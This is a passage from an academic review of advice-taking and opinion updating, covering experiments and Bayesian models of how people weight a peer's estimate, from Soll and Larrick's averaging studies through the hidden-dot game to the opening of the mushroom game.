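| 10 | 50 | never | 75 | never |
| 15 | 81 | never | 119 | 85% |
| 20 | 125 | 92% | 175 | 75% |
| 30 | 250 | 81% | 325 | 72% |

If one person's typical error is twice the other's and their errors are independent, a participant has to identify the better judge 92% of the time for choosing to be as accurate as averaging. Even if one judge is far worse than the other, she has to be right at least three times in four. A participant who knows only that the peer is another student can't identify the better judge that reliably. She may do better on individual questions, because people often know when they are guessing, and an informed peer can be much more accurate on those questions. But Soll and Larrick found that participants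 took too little account of the conditions and often chose one estimate when averaging would have been more accurate.

People can average two opinions when neither is their own. In Soll and Mannes (2011), *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants either revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's or combined other people's estimates. Participants often ignored the advice when revising but averaged when combining, although they got the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. A low opinion of the peer's record therefore can't easily explain the difference. Soll and Mannes tested two common explanations, that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the other one, and that they believe they are better at estimating, and found neither adequate.

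### A map of distance and confidence

Soll and Larrick's distribution shows that people keep, compromise and adopt, but not what leads a person to choose one of these on a given question. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) tried to find out in *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*. They first had 52 people answer 32 general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 (very unsure) to 6 (very sure). Participants didn't know that all the correct answers lay between 100 and 999. Another 59 people then answered 15 of these questions. After each one, they saw the estimate and confidence of a random member of the first group, and gave a second estimate and confidence rating. Everyone received a flat fee of €8.

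People kept their own estimate in 53% of the 885 opportunities to revise, compromised in 43% and fully adopted the peer's estimate in 4%. When they compromised, they moved 40% of the way to the peer's estimate on average, so the mean weight on the peer was about 0.43 × 0.4 + 0.04, or 0.21.

Moussaïd and colleagues sorted the revisions into a grid by distance, the gap between the two estimates divided by the participant's initial estimate, and by the participant's confidence minus the peer's. They then marked the most common response in each cell. Most participants who were more confident than the peer kept their own estimate. So did most participants at distances below about 0.3, however confident the peer was, and many of them became more confident. The peer had the most influence at distances between about 0.3 and 1.1.

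They simplified this map into a decision tree. The participant first classifies the peer's estimate as near, intermediate or far, with boundaries at 0.3 and 1.1, and then compares the two confidence ratings. In the tree, compromising means moving 40% of the way toward the peer's estimate.

| Distance | Peer is no more confident | Peer is 1–2 points more confident | Peer is 3–5 points more confident |
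|---|---|---|---|
| Near (below 0.3) | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Intermediate (0.3 to 1.1) | Keep | Compromise | Adopt |
| Far (above 1.1) | Keep | Keep | Compromise |

A participant estimates 400 with a confidence of 3, then sees that a peer estimated 600 with a confidence of 5. She revises her estimate to 480. If the peer had estimated 500 or 900 with the same confidence, she would have stayed at 400.

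This tree is the main non-Bayesian rival to the precision formula. It reproduces a low average weight, more influence for confident peers and less for distant ones, and it uses no probabilities or variances. The two accounts differ most in how the final estimate changes as the peer's estimate moves away from the participant's own. Suppose the peer's confidence is 6 and his estimate rises gradually from 400. Under the tree, the participant's answer stays at 400 until the peer reaches 520, jumps to 520, matches his estimate up to 840 and then drops to 576. The answer of a Bayesian who knows both precisions rises in a straight line. A Bayesian who doubts the peer's reliability would gradually give him less weight as the gap grew. Neither Bayesian would stay at 400 when the peer's estimate is close, unless the model includes an added tendency to keep one's own estimate, as some models fitted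 to the mushroom game do.

The sharp jumps in the tree are not evidence that people switch abruptly between responses, because each cell of the map shows only the most common response. A cell in which 55% kept their estimate and 45% compromised looks the same as one in which everybody kept. The simplification also changed some cells, so participants who were exactly as confident as the peer keep their estimates at intermediate distances in the tree, although most of them actually compromised. Moussaïd and colleagues took all the thresholds from the same 885 revisions that the tree describes, and did not fit a Bayesian model for comparison.

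The measure of distance is also asymmetric. A peer whose estimate is below the participant's can be at most 1 away, so the "far" row contains only peers whose estimates were more than about twice the participant's.

If people do compare confidence in this way, they are using a poor guide to accuracy. Among the first group's answers, confidence had almost no correlation with error (−0.03). Only the top rating meant much: 80% of answers with a confidence of 6 were within 30% of the truth, compared with 61% at a confidence of 5 and fewer than half at 4. Ratings of 1 and 2 did not differ in accuracy. A Bayesian who knew these figures would give a lot of weight to a peer who rated himself 6 and little weight to a difference between 2 and 4, whereas in the tree only the size of the difference matters.

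Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated 52 people who followed the tree and met in random pairs for 300 rounds. Under DeGroot's rule, a group that reaches agreement settles on a weighted average of its first opinions. The simulated groups instead gathered around a few very confident people, or around a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree and grew more confident with each meeting. Their final opinions were not significantly related to the true answer or to the average initial opinion. The simulation assumes that people keep using the same tree after many meetings, which the experiment did not test.

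### Whether to move, and how far

The tree allows one response to each situation. A statistical model by Himmelstein gives each response a probability instead, and Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, used it to reanalyse three earlier studies. They call it a dual-hurdle model, because the participant has to get past two all-or-nothing responses, a weight of 0 and a weight of 1, before the question of how far to move comes up. The probabilities at this stage are

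P(keep) = eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

P(adopt) = eᵇ / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are sums of predictors, such as the distance or the peer's competence, each multiplied by a coefficient estimated from the data. If the participant compromises, her weight comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its mean, m, depends on the same predictors through separate coefficients. The average weight is P(adopt) + P(compromise) × m.

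The shares in Moussaïd and colleagues' data correspond to a = 0.21 and b = −2.37, with m = 0.4 and an average weight of 0.21. If a better description of the peer raised the average weight to 0.30, this could be because the share of people who keep their own estimate fell from 53% to 31%, or because those who compromise moved 60% of the way to the peer's estimate instead of 40%. The dual-hurdle model can distinguish these two changes, which produce the same average weight.

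Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to Schultze and colleagues' data on distances between European capitals. They confirmed that peers with nearby estimates got low weights mostly because people did not move at all. But the general egocentric discounting came from people who compromised and moved too little. This isn't true of every task. In Schultze and colleagues' experiment on dates in German history, when the peer's estimate was moderately far from their own, about 40% of participants kept their estimates and the average weight was about 0.33, so those who moved went roughly 55% of the way on average. Some of them adopted the peer's date outright, which raises that figure, but much of the discounting in that experiment must have come from people who didn't move.

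In a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm. Himmelstein and Budescu traced this to the first stage, where both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt an algorithm's estimate outright. How far they moved when they compromised did not explain the effect.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgment. This is an interpretation, because the weights don't measure effort. A weight of exactly 0 also doesn't always mean that the person decided to ignore the peer, since rounding can hide a small shift.

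In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies and participants varied a great deal. In some studies, people kept their estimates more often than they compromised, as in Moussaïd and colleagues' experiment. The result fits Soll and Larrick's figures better than it may seem to, because they counted only a weight near 0.5 as averaging. Their 20% of averages and the 30% or so of other partial moves together make compromises about half of their trials.

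The dual-hurdle model is compatible with Bayesian reasoning at the second stage, or even at both stages. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* combines Bayesian updating with simple heuristics to describe people who see several peers' opinions at once.

### Testing one person at a time

Three peaks in a pooled distribution could mean that each person switches between strategies, or that some people always keep and others always average. Distinguishing these possibilities requires many similar questions per person. Love and colleagues gave 89 participants 105 such trials. On each trial, participants saw a field of blue and orange dots and marked the proportion of the colours on a sliding scale. They then saw a recommendation from a computer program, except on a fifth of the trials, and marked a second answer. After each trial, they saw the true proportion.

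The program's recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, within 10 points for the next twenty trials, and then within 1.5 points again. The last column of the table gives the weight from the precision formula, using average errors in place of standard deviations as before.

| Program | Initial error | Program's error | Final error | Weight on the program | Weight from the formula |
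|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

Participants responded to the change in accuracy, but much less than the formula recommends. They gave the inaccurate program slightly too much weight and the accurate one far too little.

Love and colleagues then compared three models of each participant's shifts. In the first, the shift is proportional to the distance, so the weight is constant. In the second, the weight rises with distance, as if the participant doubted herself. In the third, it falls with distance, as if she doubted the program. The constant-weight model fitted best for 63 of the 89 participants in the opening phase and 50 in the final phase, but for only 36 in both. The rising-weight model fitted best in both phases for four participants, and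 the falling-weight model for none.

Love and colleagues call this simple averaging, but they use the term for any constant weight, including 0 and 1. They did not fit a model in which a person keeps their own estimate on some trials and adopts the peer's on others. They judged from plots of individual participants that few people did this.

Their data also raise a doubt about the three peaks. Truncating weights to the range from 0 to 1 produced peaks at both ends, because 26% of the weights lay outside that range. Without truncation, the peaks disappeared. Only 4.6% of the weights lay outside the range in Soll and Larrick's data, so truncation can't have produced most of the peaks there. The difference probably comes from the way people answered. Someone who types the same number twice keeps her estimate exactly, but someone who tries to click the same spot on a slider will usually land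 a little to one side. A slider therefore hides cases where people meant to keep their estimates, while typing may exaggerate how often they do.

Love and colleagues' participants also made the same kind of judgment repeatedly and could see how well their strategy worked. Soll and Larrick's participants answered varied questions without feedback, and may have switched strategies because they had no reason to prefer one.

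Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, gave feedback on every trial and still found a mixture of strategies. Their 24 participants each judged 480 times which of two boxes held more dots, answering on a scale from "certainly left" to "certainly right". A virtual advisor, who was right about ten percentage points more often than they were, then told them "left" or "right", and they could revise their answer. The advice was free in half the blocks and took one point off their score in the other half. A correct answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five.

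Participants paid for advice about 80% of the time when they were least confident and never when they were most confident. Their confidence predicted their requests, and knowing the objective difficulty of the trial did not improve the prediction.

Participants did not follow Bayes' rule when the advisor disagreed with them. For a choice between two answers, the rule divides the participant's odds of being right by the advisor's. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of being right, and an advisor who is right 80% of the time disagrees, her chance falls to 27%, so she should switch. If she starts at 90%, it falls only to 69%, so she should keep her answer with less confidence. The drop should therefore be smaller for more confident participants, but in the data it was larger. Participants mostly ignored the advice, kept their answer with slightly less confidence, or switched and marked the lowest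 possible confidence in the new answer. Those who switched all ended at the same confidence, so the ones who had been most confident moved furthest.

The advice raised participants' accuracy from 71% to 76%, but they could have gained more from it. The accuracy rates imply that the advisor was right in nearly two thirds of the disagreements, yet participants changed their minds in only 32% of them when the advice was free. Individual rates ranged from 0% to 72%, and no participant showed a clearly Bayesian pattern.

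Pescetelli and colleagues consider a more elaborate Bayesian, who assumes that the advisor finds the same trials hard as she does. She would give his opinion little weight when she was guessing and more when she felt sure. This would produce larger drops at high confidence, but not the separate clusters of responses. The comparison is weaker in how it converts confidence marks into probabilities. The model ranks each person's marks and spreads them evenly between 50% and 100%, and people may not use the scale that way. But a different conversion would not easily turn a mixture of ignoring and switching into one smooth rule.

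### What a wrong weight costs

For two independent, unbiased estimates, the mean squared error is a quadratic function of the weight w. If the best weight is w*, giving w instead adds

(w − w*)² × (s² + t²)

to the mean squared error. The square explains why a slightly wrong weight costs so little. If the weight also varies from question to question, for no good reason, the average cost is

[(average w − w*)² + variance of w] × (s² + t²)

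When two people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight on the peer's estimate is 0.5 and s² + t² is 200. For the participant who keeps her own estimate 70% of the time and adopts the peer's 30% of the time, egocentric discounting lowers the average weight and adds 0.2² × 200 = 8 to her mean squared error. Her switching adds 0.21 × 200 = 42, about five times as much. With Moussaïd and colleagues' mixture of responses, the low average weight would add about 17 and the variation about 18, for a total error of about 84 instead of the 50 that the best weight would give.

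These are upper limits on how much accuracy people lose by varying their weights, since they vary them partly for good reasons. Yaniv's better informed participants gave more weight to invented estimates that pointed towards the truth. Pescetelli and colleagues' participants changed their minds in 35% of the cases where they had been wrong and 25% of those where they had been right. Both groups had some ability to tell when to listen, but it was limited.

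Bednarik and Schultze compared weighting with a mixed strategy that follows from Soll and Larrick's analysis. People using the mixed strategy average the two estimates unless one person's error variance seems more than three times the other's, in which case they choose the better person's estimate. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting works better in a wide range of situations, because choosing the wrong person adds so much error. Suppose a participant is exactly as good as her peer but believes that his error variance is four times hers. If she weights the estimates accordingly, she gives his a weight of 0.2 and her mean squared error is 68, compared with 100 if she chooses her own estimate.

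Choosing one estimate is better than combining the two in one situation, when the participant knows that the peer is better but does not know how much better. If her error variance is 100 and the peer's is 10, but she believes that hers is only 1.2 times his, she gives his estimate a weight of 0.55 and has a mean squared error of about 24. Adopting his estimate would have reduced it to 10. Love and colleagues' participants were in much the same position with the accurate program. They gave it a weight of 0.57 and had an average error of 1.58, compared with 0.75 if they had copied its answer every time.

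## The hidden-dot game: a Bayesian model of trust and distance

When a participant doesn't know how reliable a peer is, the distance between their estimates gives her some evidence, which the precision formula ignores. In earlier experiments, Yaniv's better informed students gave less weight to peers whose estimates were far from their own, while Jayles and colleagues' participants gave such peers more. One team built an online game to test a model of a Bayesian who is unsure how reliable the peer is.

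### Knowing oneself better than the peer

Ravazzolo and Røisland (2011), in *Why Do People Place Lower Weight on Advice Far from Their Own Initial Opinion?*, show that it can be rational to discount advice far from one's own opinion when one has imperfect knowledge of the adviser's competence. In their 2010 working paper, they trace this result to one assumption, that the decision maker knows more about her own competence than about the adviser's.

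A small example, with numbers made up for illustration, shows why the assumption matters. A participant knows that her errors have a standard deviation of 10. She thinks the peer is equally likely to be as good as she is or much worse, with a standard deviation of 40. The precision formula gives his estimate a weight of 0.5 if he is good and 0.06 if he is poor. The gap between their estimates has a standard deviation of 14 if he is good and 41 if he is poor. A gap of 10 is more than twice as likely with a good peer, so she becomes 70% sure that he is good. A gap of 60 almost never occurs with a good peer, so she concludes that he is poor. Her best weight is the average of 0.5 and 0.06, weighted by her probabilities that he is good or poor after seeing the gap.

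The last column of the table reverses the situation. The participant knows that the peer's standard deviation is 10 but doesn't know whether her own is 10 or 40.

| Distance | Probability that the doubtful person is good | Weight on the peer if she doubts him | Weight on the peer if she doubts herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
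| 60 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

A large gap means that somebody is probably wrong, and she blames whichever person she is less sure about, herself or her peer. If she is equally unsure about both, the gap lowers her trust in both equally, and the weight stays at 0.5 at every distance. This fits Yaniv's second study, in which the better informed participants discounted distant estimates and the less informed did not. It may also explain part of the disagreement between the teams, because Jayles and colleagues asked questions so hard that many participants had good reason to doubt themselves.

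The argument shows that discounting distant peers can be reasonable, not that people who do it are right. Someone who wrongly believes she knows her own competence will reason the same way and blame the peer for gaps her own errors caused. In Moussaïd and colleagues' data, people's confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. *Seeking advice* counts Ravazzolo and Røisland's theory among the explanations based on unequal information, and points out that the usual experiment never lets participants get more information. If they could, they might find out whether they or the peer were the exception.

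### A peer who may be guessing

Martins (2009), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*, derived a full formula for a similar idea. Researchers in his field, opinion dynamics, simulate how opinions spread through a population. He wanted a reason for simulated people to ignore those who disagree strongly with them. Under the precision formula, however, a peer with a more distant opinion moves them further, and after enough meetings everybody agrees.

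In Martins's model, the peer either knows something about the quantity or is guessing. The participant's trust, p, is the probability she assigns, before seeing his estimate, to the peer knowing something. Martins assumed that people don't tell each other how uncertain they are, so the participant assumes the peer's standard deviation is the same as hers. Adams, White and Araujo (2021), in *The Role of Mistrust in the Modelling of Opinion Adoption*, dropped this assumption, and the derivation here follows their more general version.

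As before, x is the participant's estimate with standard deviation s, and y is the peer's with standard deviation t. Let d be the gap, y − x. If the peer knows something, the gap is the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is s² + t². The probability density of a gap of size d is then

f(d) = exp[−d² / 2(s² + t²)] / √(2π(s² + t²))

If he is guessing, his number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of length L, so the density is 1/L at every distance. Bayes' rule compares how well the two possibilities predict the gap and turns p into an updated trust:

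p* = p f(d) / [p f(d) + (1 − p)/L]

If the peer knows something, the participant should move by w × d, where w = s²/(s² + t²) is the weight from the precision formula. If he is guessing, his number contains no information and she should not move. Since she can't be sure which is true, her best estimate is the average of the two answers, weighted by p* and 1 − p*:

revised estimate = x + p* × w × d

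The weight on the peer is therefore p* times the precision weight. When p is 1, p* is also 1, so the simple formula applies.

Suppose that both standard deviations are 10, p is 0.8, and a guessing peer names any number from 0 to 200 with equal probability. The participant says 60 and the peer says 100. The density of a gap of 40 is 0.00052 if the peer knows something and 0.005, almost ten times as high, if he is guessing. Multiplying these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.00041 and 0.001, so p*, the updated probability that the peer knows something, is 0.00041/0.00141, or 0.29. If the participant were certain that the peer knew something, she would move half the gap, from 60 to 80. With p* at 0.29, she moves 0.29 × 20, or 5.8, to about 66.

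| Distance | Updated trust p* | Weight on the peer | Shift | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| 60 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

The weight keeps falling as distance increases, but the shift first grows and then shrinks. It is largest, at 10.7, for a peer about 28 away, which is twice the standard deviation of the gap. Social judgment theory also predicts that the shift grows and then shrinks, but Schultze and colleagues found only the growth. Martins's model can fit this result if participants thought their errors were so large that even the most distant peers were within the range where the shift is still growing, but the experiments didn't measure those beliefs.

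The last column comes from the variance of the participant's new belief,

s²(1 − p*w) + p*(1 − p*)(wd)²

The first term is smaller than s² because the peer may have given her real information. The second term is her new doubt about which of two answers is right, 60 or 80 in the example. Agreement makes her more certain than she was before hearing from the peer, and moderate disagreement makes her less certain. At a distance of 60 she dismisses him and is almost as certain as she was at the start. This fits Schultze and colleagues' finding that confidence rose most after agreement.

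Trust affects both the size of the largest shift and the distance at which it occurs. With everything else as in the example:

| Trust p | Distance with the largest shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 10.7 |
| 0.99 | 41 | 18.3 |

Martins ran his simulations with p at 0.7 and at 0.99 and found only minor differences in how many opinions survived. He concluded that the exact value mainly affects how fast people change their minds. But p matters a lot in a single exchange between two people.

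Martins makes two other simplifications. First, his simulated people don't consider how a peer reached his opinion, including whether he learned it from them. A complete Bayesian would consider this, but doing so leads to an endless chain of each person modelling the other. Second, the simulated people remember only the centre and spread of their belief, although the exact result of one exchange is a lopsided mixture of two bell curves. Martins calls the rules a simple approximation and does not present the people who follow them as fully rational.

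### From fading trust to a cut-off

Around 2000, several groups of modellers explained lasting disagreement with a simpler rule, bounded confidence. People compromise with anyone whose opinion is within some threshold distance of their own and ignore everybody else. Separate camps persist in simulations of this rule, but it doesn't explain why a person should have a threshold or how a researcher could measure it.

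Martins obtained bounded confidence from his own model by rounding p* to 0 or 1. A person who rounds treats the peer as certainly informed when p* is above one half and as certainly guessing when it is below. Setting p* to one half and solving for the distance gives the threshold:

threshold = √(s² + t²) × √(2 ln K), where K = pL / [(1 − p)√(2π(s² + t²))]

In the worked example, the threshold is 35. Someone who rounds moves 17 towards a peer who is 34 away but doesn't move towards one who is 36 away, while an exact Bayesian moves about 9 in both cases. If both standard deviations are 5, the threshold drops to 20. The threshold therefore depends mostly on how uncertain people are, which an experimenter can measure or control.

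Martins checked that the exact and rounded rules have similar effects in a simulated group of 10,000 people with opinions between 0 and 1. Seven separate opinions survived when everyone's standard deviation stayed at 0.02, but the group reached a consensus when it stayed at 0.1. When people also updated their standard deviations, the average fell from 0.1 to 0.000016 after ten million meetings, and people became so certain that almost nobody could influence anyone else. In *A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates*, he had each person use p* as their trust in the same peer at their next meeting, and the group split into camps that trusted only their own members.

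Rounding makes Martins's model look more like Moussaïd and colleagues' decision tree, in which people also ignore most peers whose estimates are far from their own. But Martins's model gives the closest peers the largest weight, while in the tree people keep their estimate when the peer's is close. Schultze and colleagues found that people usually do keep their estimate in that case.

### Searching for the dot

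To test the model, an experimenter needs to know p, but in a quiz about the Suez Canal nobody knows how likely a participant thinks it is that a peer is guessing. The 2021 paper proposed an experiment in which the researcher supplies the participant's opinion and uncertainty, as well as the peer's opinion, uncertainty and trustworthiness. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, turned the proposal into an online game open to anyone.

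A dot was hidden in a black box on the screen. The player clicked, and a blue circle appeared that had an 80% chance of containing the dot. The instructions said that the blue circle was always reliable, and the researchers hoped that players would treat it as their own opinion. The next click showed a red circle, which stood for the peer's opinion. It also supposedly had an 80% chance of containing the dot, but sometimes the computer had placed it at random. A traffic light showed how likely the red circle was to be genuine, with green meaning 80%, yellow 50% and red 20%. The player then drew her own circle where she believed the dot was.

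The centre of the blue circle corresponds to x and its size to s. Likewise, the red circle gives y and t, and the light gives p. Compared with the blue circle, players got more points for being closer to the dot and for drawing a smaller circle. Adams and colleagues designed the score without reference to Martins's formula, so that the scoring would not train people to follow it. In the cover story, an eccentric trillionaire called Monsieur Dotte offered a cash prize, but the instructions made clear that the cash was only a score and that nobody would be paid.

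The team advertised the game on Facebook and YouTube and through the mathematics school of their Queensland university, and encouraged players to invite others. They recorded 3,760 games from 257 internet addresses, counting each address as one participant. The median player completed 10 games, and the most active tenth played 35% of the total. Scores didn't rise with practice, so players probably weren't learning the game.

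### Overlapping circles and separate ones

Adams and colleagues compared each player's shift towards the red circle with the shift the model predicted. In the full data, one group of games followed the prediction, and in another group players moved although the model predicted almost no movement. They then separated the games by whether the circles clearly overlapped, which they defined as a distance between the centres of less than 0.8 times the sum of the radii. Of the 3,760 games, 1,966 met this condition.

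For the overlapping circles, they fitted a straight line through zero relating the actual shifts to the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means players moved, on average, as far as the model predicted, and R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. They did the same for the change in the circle's area, their measure of the player's uncertainty.

| Reliability of the red circle | Shift: slope | Shift: R² | Area: slope | Area: R² |
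|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.01 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| All games | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.003 |

At medium and high reliability, players moved about as far on average as the model predicted. Individual games varied widely, and even at 80% reliability the model explains only 15% of the variation. Adams and colleagues attribute this to outliers, such as players who drew the largest possible circle to see what would happen, and to the many games in which people moved away from the red circle.

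The model predicted players' uncertainty poorly except when the red circle was 80% reliable. Adams and colleagues point to the game's minimum circle radius of five pixels, which limited how certain a player could appear. The scoring may be a bigger problem, because players earned points for small circles but were not rewarded for drawing one that would contain the dot 80% of the time. The size of a player's circle therefore reflects what she thought would score well as much as how sure she was.

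When the circles don't clearly overlap, the model usually predicts that players will stay near the blue circle, because a red circle that far away is probably random. Players often did not do this. The table gives the weight players put on the peer, which is their shift as a share of the distance between the circles' centres.

| Reliability of the red circle | Games | Mean weight | Median weight | Middle half of the weights |
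|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 824 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| 50% | 576 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.39 |
| 80% | 394 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.72 |

With an unreliable red circle, most players redrew the blue one. At 80% reliability, the weights had distinct peaks, and Adams and colleagues concluded that people were choosing whether to keep the blue circle, compromise or adopt the red one. They suggest that people simplify the problem when they see two separate circles, since the dot must be in one or the other.

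They also found it striking that the mean of 0.44 was close to the 40% that Moussaïd and colleagues reported for people who compromised. But the 40% excludes everyone who kept their own estimate or adopted their peer's, whereas the 0.44 is an average over all games with a reliable red circle, whichever response the player chose. The comparable average over all responses in Moussaïd and colleagues' data is about 0.21.

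The line between the two groups of games is also hard to interpret, because Adams and colleagues chose it after looking at the data and it doesn't match the distance at which a Bayesian would stop trusting the peer. In the worked example, each circle would have a radius of about 13, so games would count as separate once the distance reached 21. At that distance p* is still 0.89, and it doesn't drop below one half until 35. Some of the movement in the separate games may therefore be what a Bayesian would do.

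The predictions may be slightly off. Adams and colleagues converted radii into standard deviations as if the dot could lie only along a line, where 80% of a bell curve lies within about 1.29 standard deviations of the centre. In two dimensions, the matching radius is 1.79 standard deviations. If the game scattered the dot in both directions, the predictions overstate the uncertainty in each circle by about 40% and probably predict too much trust in distant red circles. The 2022 paper also inverts the ratio of the two radii given in the 2021 derivation. If the calculations contain the same error, the predictions are wrong whenever the circles differ in size.

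### Moving away from the peer

In a third of the games with overlapping circles and 20% reliability, players moved more than five pixels away from the red circle. The share was 15% at 50% reliability and 9% at 80%. Smaller movements away are probably failed attempts to redraw the blue circle, but Adams and colleagues think that many players with an unreliable red circle moved away on purpose. They suggest that these players took an unreliable red circle close to the blue one as a sign that the dot was less likely to be in the blue circle.

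This would be a mistake under the rules of the game. A random circle gives no information about where the dot is or isn't, and there is still a 20% chance that the circle is genuine, so the best response is always to move slightly towards it. A negative weight would make sense only for a peer who tends to be wrong in a predictable direction. People may have assumed that a peer who is usually unreliable is also usually wrong.

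### A reanalysis of the same games

Adams and colleagues tested their predictions only against the hypothesis of no relationship. Anyone who moves a fixed fraction of the way to the red circle would also produce a positive slope, so the test can't show that the effect of distance comes from fading trust. In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) used data from the same games to learn the influence curve, the weight at each distance.

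Their model has two modes. With some probability, the player responds to the red circle, whose pull may depend on the distance. Otherwise she stays near the blue circle. The researchers see only where she drew her circle, so their algorithm estimates how likely each game is to belong to each mode, adjusts the pull and the other parameters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They tried a constant pull, a bounded-confidence cut-off, a smoothed cut-off, a pull that turns into repulsion at long distances, and a flexible curve with no fixed shape. They judged each version by how well it predicted the games of players left out of the fitting.

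The flexible curve predicted no better than a constant pull at any of the three levels of reliability, once the model allowed for a chance of staying.

| Reliability of the red circle | Games | Probability of responding | Pull when responding | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,051 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1,097 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1,114 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Adding a chance of staying to the model multiplied the likelihood of each held-out answer by 1.14 to 1.28, while allowing a curved pull had raised it by less than 1%. A more reliable peer thus changed both whether players moved and how far they moved when they did.

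Distance seems to have mainly affected whether players moved. At 80% reliability, Thompson and colleagues estimate that about 95% of players responded to a red circle 35 pixels away and only 56% to one 210 pixels away. At 50% reliability, the share fell from 76% to 52%, and at 20% it didn't fall. A researcher who ignored the staying mode would see the average weight decline with distance and conclude that people gradually lose trust.

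The average weight also declines in Martins's model, so we need individual answers to tell the two accounts apart. For a peer 40 away in the worked example, everyone who follows Martins's formula moves 5.8. A group could reach the same average if 29% of its members moved 20 and the rest stayed at 60. These people would be using p* as the chance of believing the peer, when they should use it as a weight. This is only one reading of the results. If people do this, their mean squared error would be about 83 higher than the 168 for someone who follows the formula, whereas always staying at 60 would add only 34.

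The reanalysis is less decisive than the table suggests. Thompson and colleagues did not fit Martins's formula itself, and they ignored the sizes of the circles, which should change the pull from game to game. They also used the same parameters for all players, so if some people always stayed and others always moved, their model would describe everyone as sometimes staying. Their estimate that more people stay at long distances assumes a constant pull, and they acknowledge that a pull that changes with distance could explain part of this pattern. They also left out 498 games that they report had other levels of reliability, although Adams and colleagues describe only three levels and sort all 3,760 games under them.

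### Whether a circle can stand for an opinion

Players in the game didn't form an estimate of their own. The trillionaire who ran the game gave them the blue circle, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have doubted him and never taken the circle as their own opinion. Soll and Mannes found that people discount a peer's estimate when they revise their own but tend to average when they combine two estimates from others, so a player who saw both the blue and red circles as outside advice would tend to average them.

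The results fit this suspicion. When the circles overlapped and the red one was reasonably reliable, players moved about as far as the Bayesian model predicted, with no sign of egocentric discounting. In ordinary estimation tasks, people give an unknown peer a weight of 0.37 when 0.5 would be right. Discounting may have disappeared in the game because players had no opinion of their own. But players also knew exactly how accurate each circle was, so they had less reason to underrate the peer. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but a version in which some players first searched for the dot and drew their own blue circle could.

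The red circle also differs from a real peer. When it is unreliable, the computer has placed it anywhere in the box with equal probability, which is why distance is such good evidence. Real people who are wrong usually make plausible mistakes, and people who want to deceive have a reason to give a believable number. Their misleading estimates would often be close to the participant's own, so a small gap would be much weaker evidence that the peer could be trusted. The 2021 paper presents p as a measure of mistrust that covers deliberate deception, but the formula describes only a peer who guesses at random.

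The game tests whether people can use a stated reliability together with a distance, and an artificial peer is an advantage for this purpose. Thompson and colleagues' other datasets give some idea of what changes when the peer is a person. They refitted a 2017 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which participants made numerical estimates and saw the estimate of one other participant. People left their answer exactly unchanged in 30% of cases. Among those who changed it, allowing for a staying mode again improved the predictions, but the pull rose with distance, as in Jayles and colleagues' data. In a 2016 study by Takács and colleagues, students in Groningen rated their agreement with various issues, saw another person's rating and could revise their own. Between 56% and 61% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. Among the rest, a flexible curve described the movement better than a constant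 pull, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for staying. None of these datasets showed distant opinions driving people away. The tendency to stay put therefore appears with human peers as well as with circles, while the constant pull may be a feature of the game.

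## The mushroom game: one's own certainty and the peer's confidence

The hidden-dot game gave players their opinion. *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (Hofmans and van den Bos, 2025) describes a game in which people form their own estimate, but the experimenters control how much evidence they have for it. The participant plays a villager who estimates what percentage of the mushrooms in a nearby forest are blue rather than red. Before each estimate she walks through five fields and sees either 5 or 45 mushrooms, a good but inexact sample of the forest. She then sees the estimate of a peer from a village on the other side of the forest, who walked through different fields, along with the peer's confidence (low, medium or high). Finally, she gives a second estimate.

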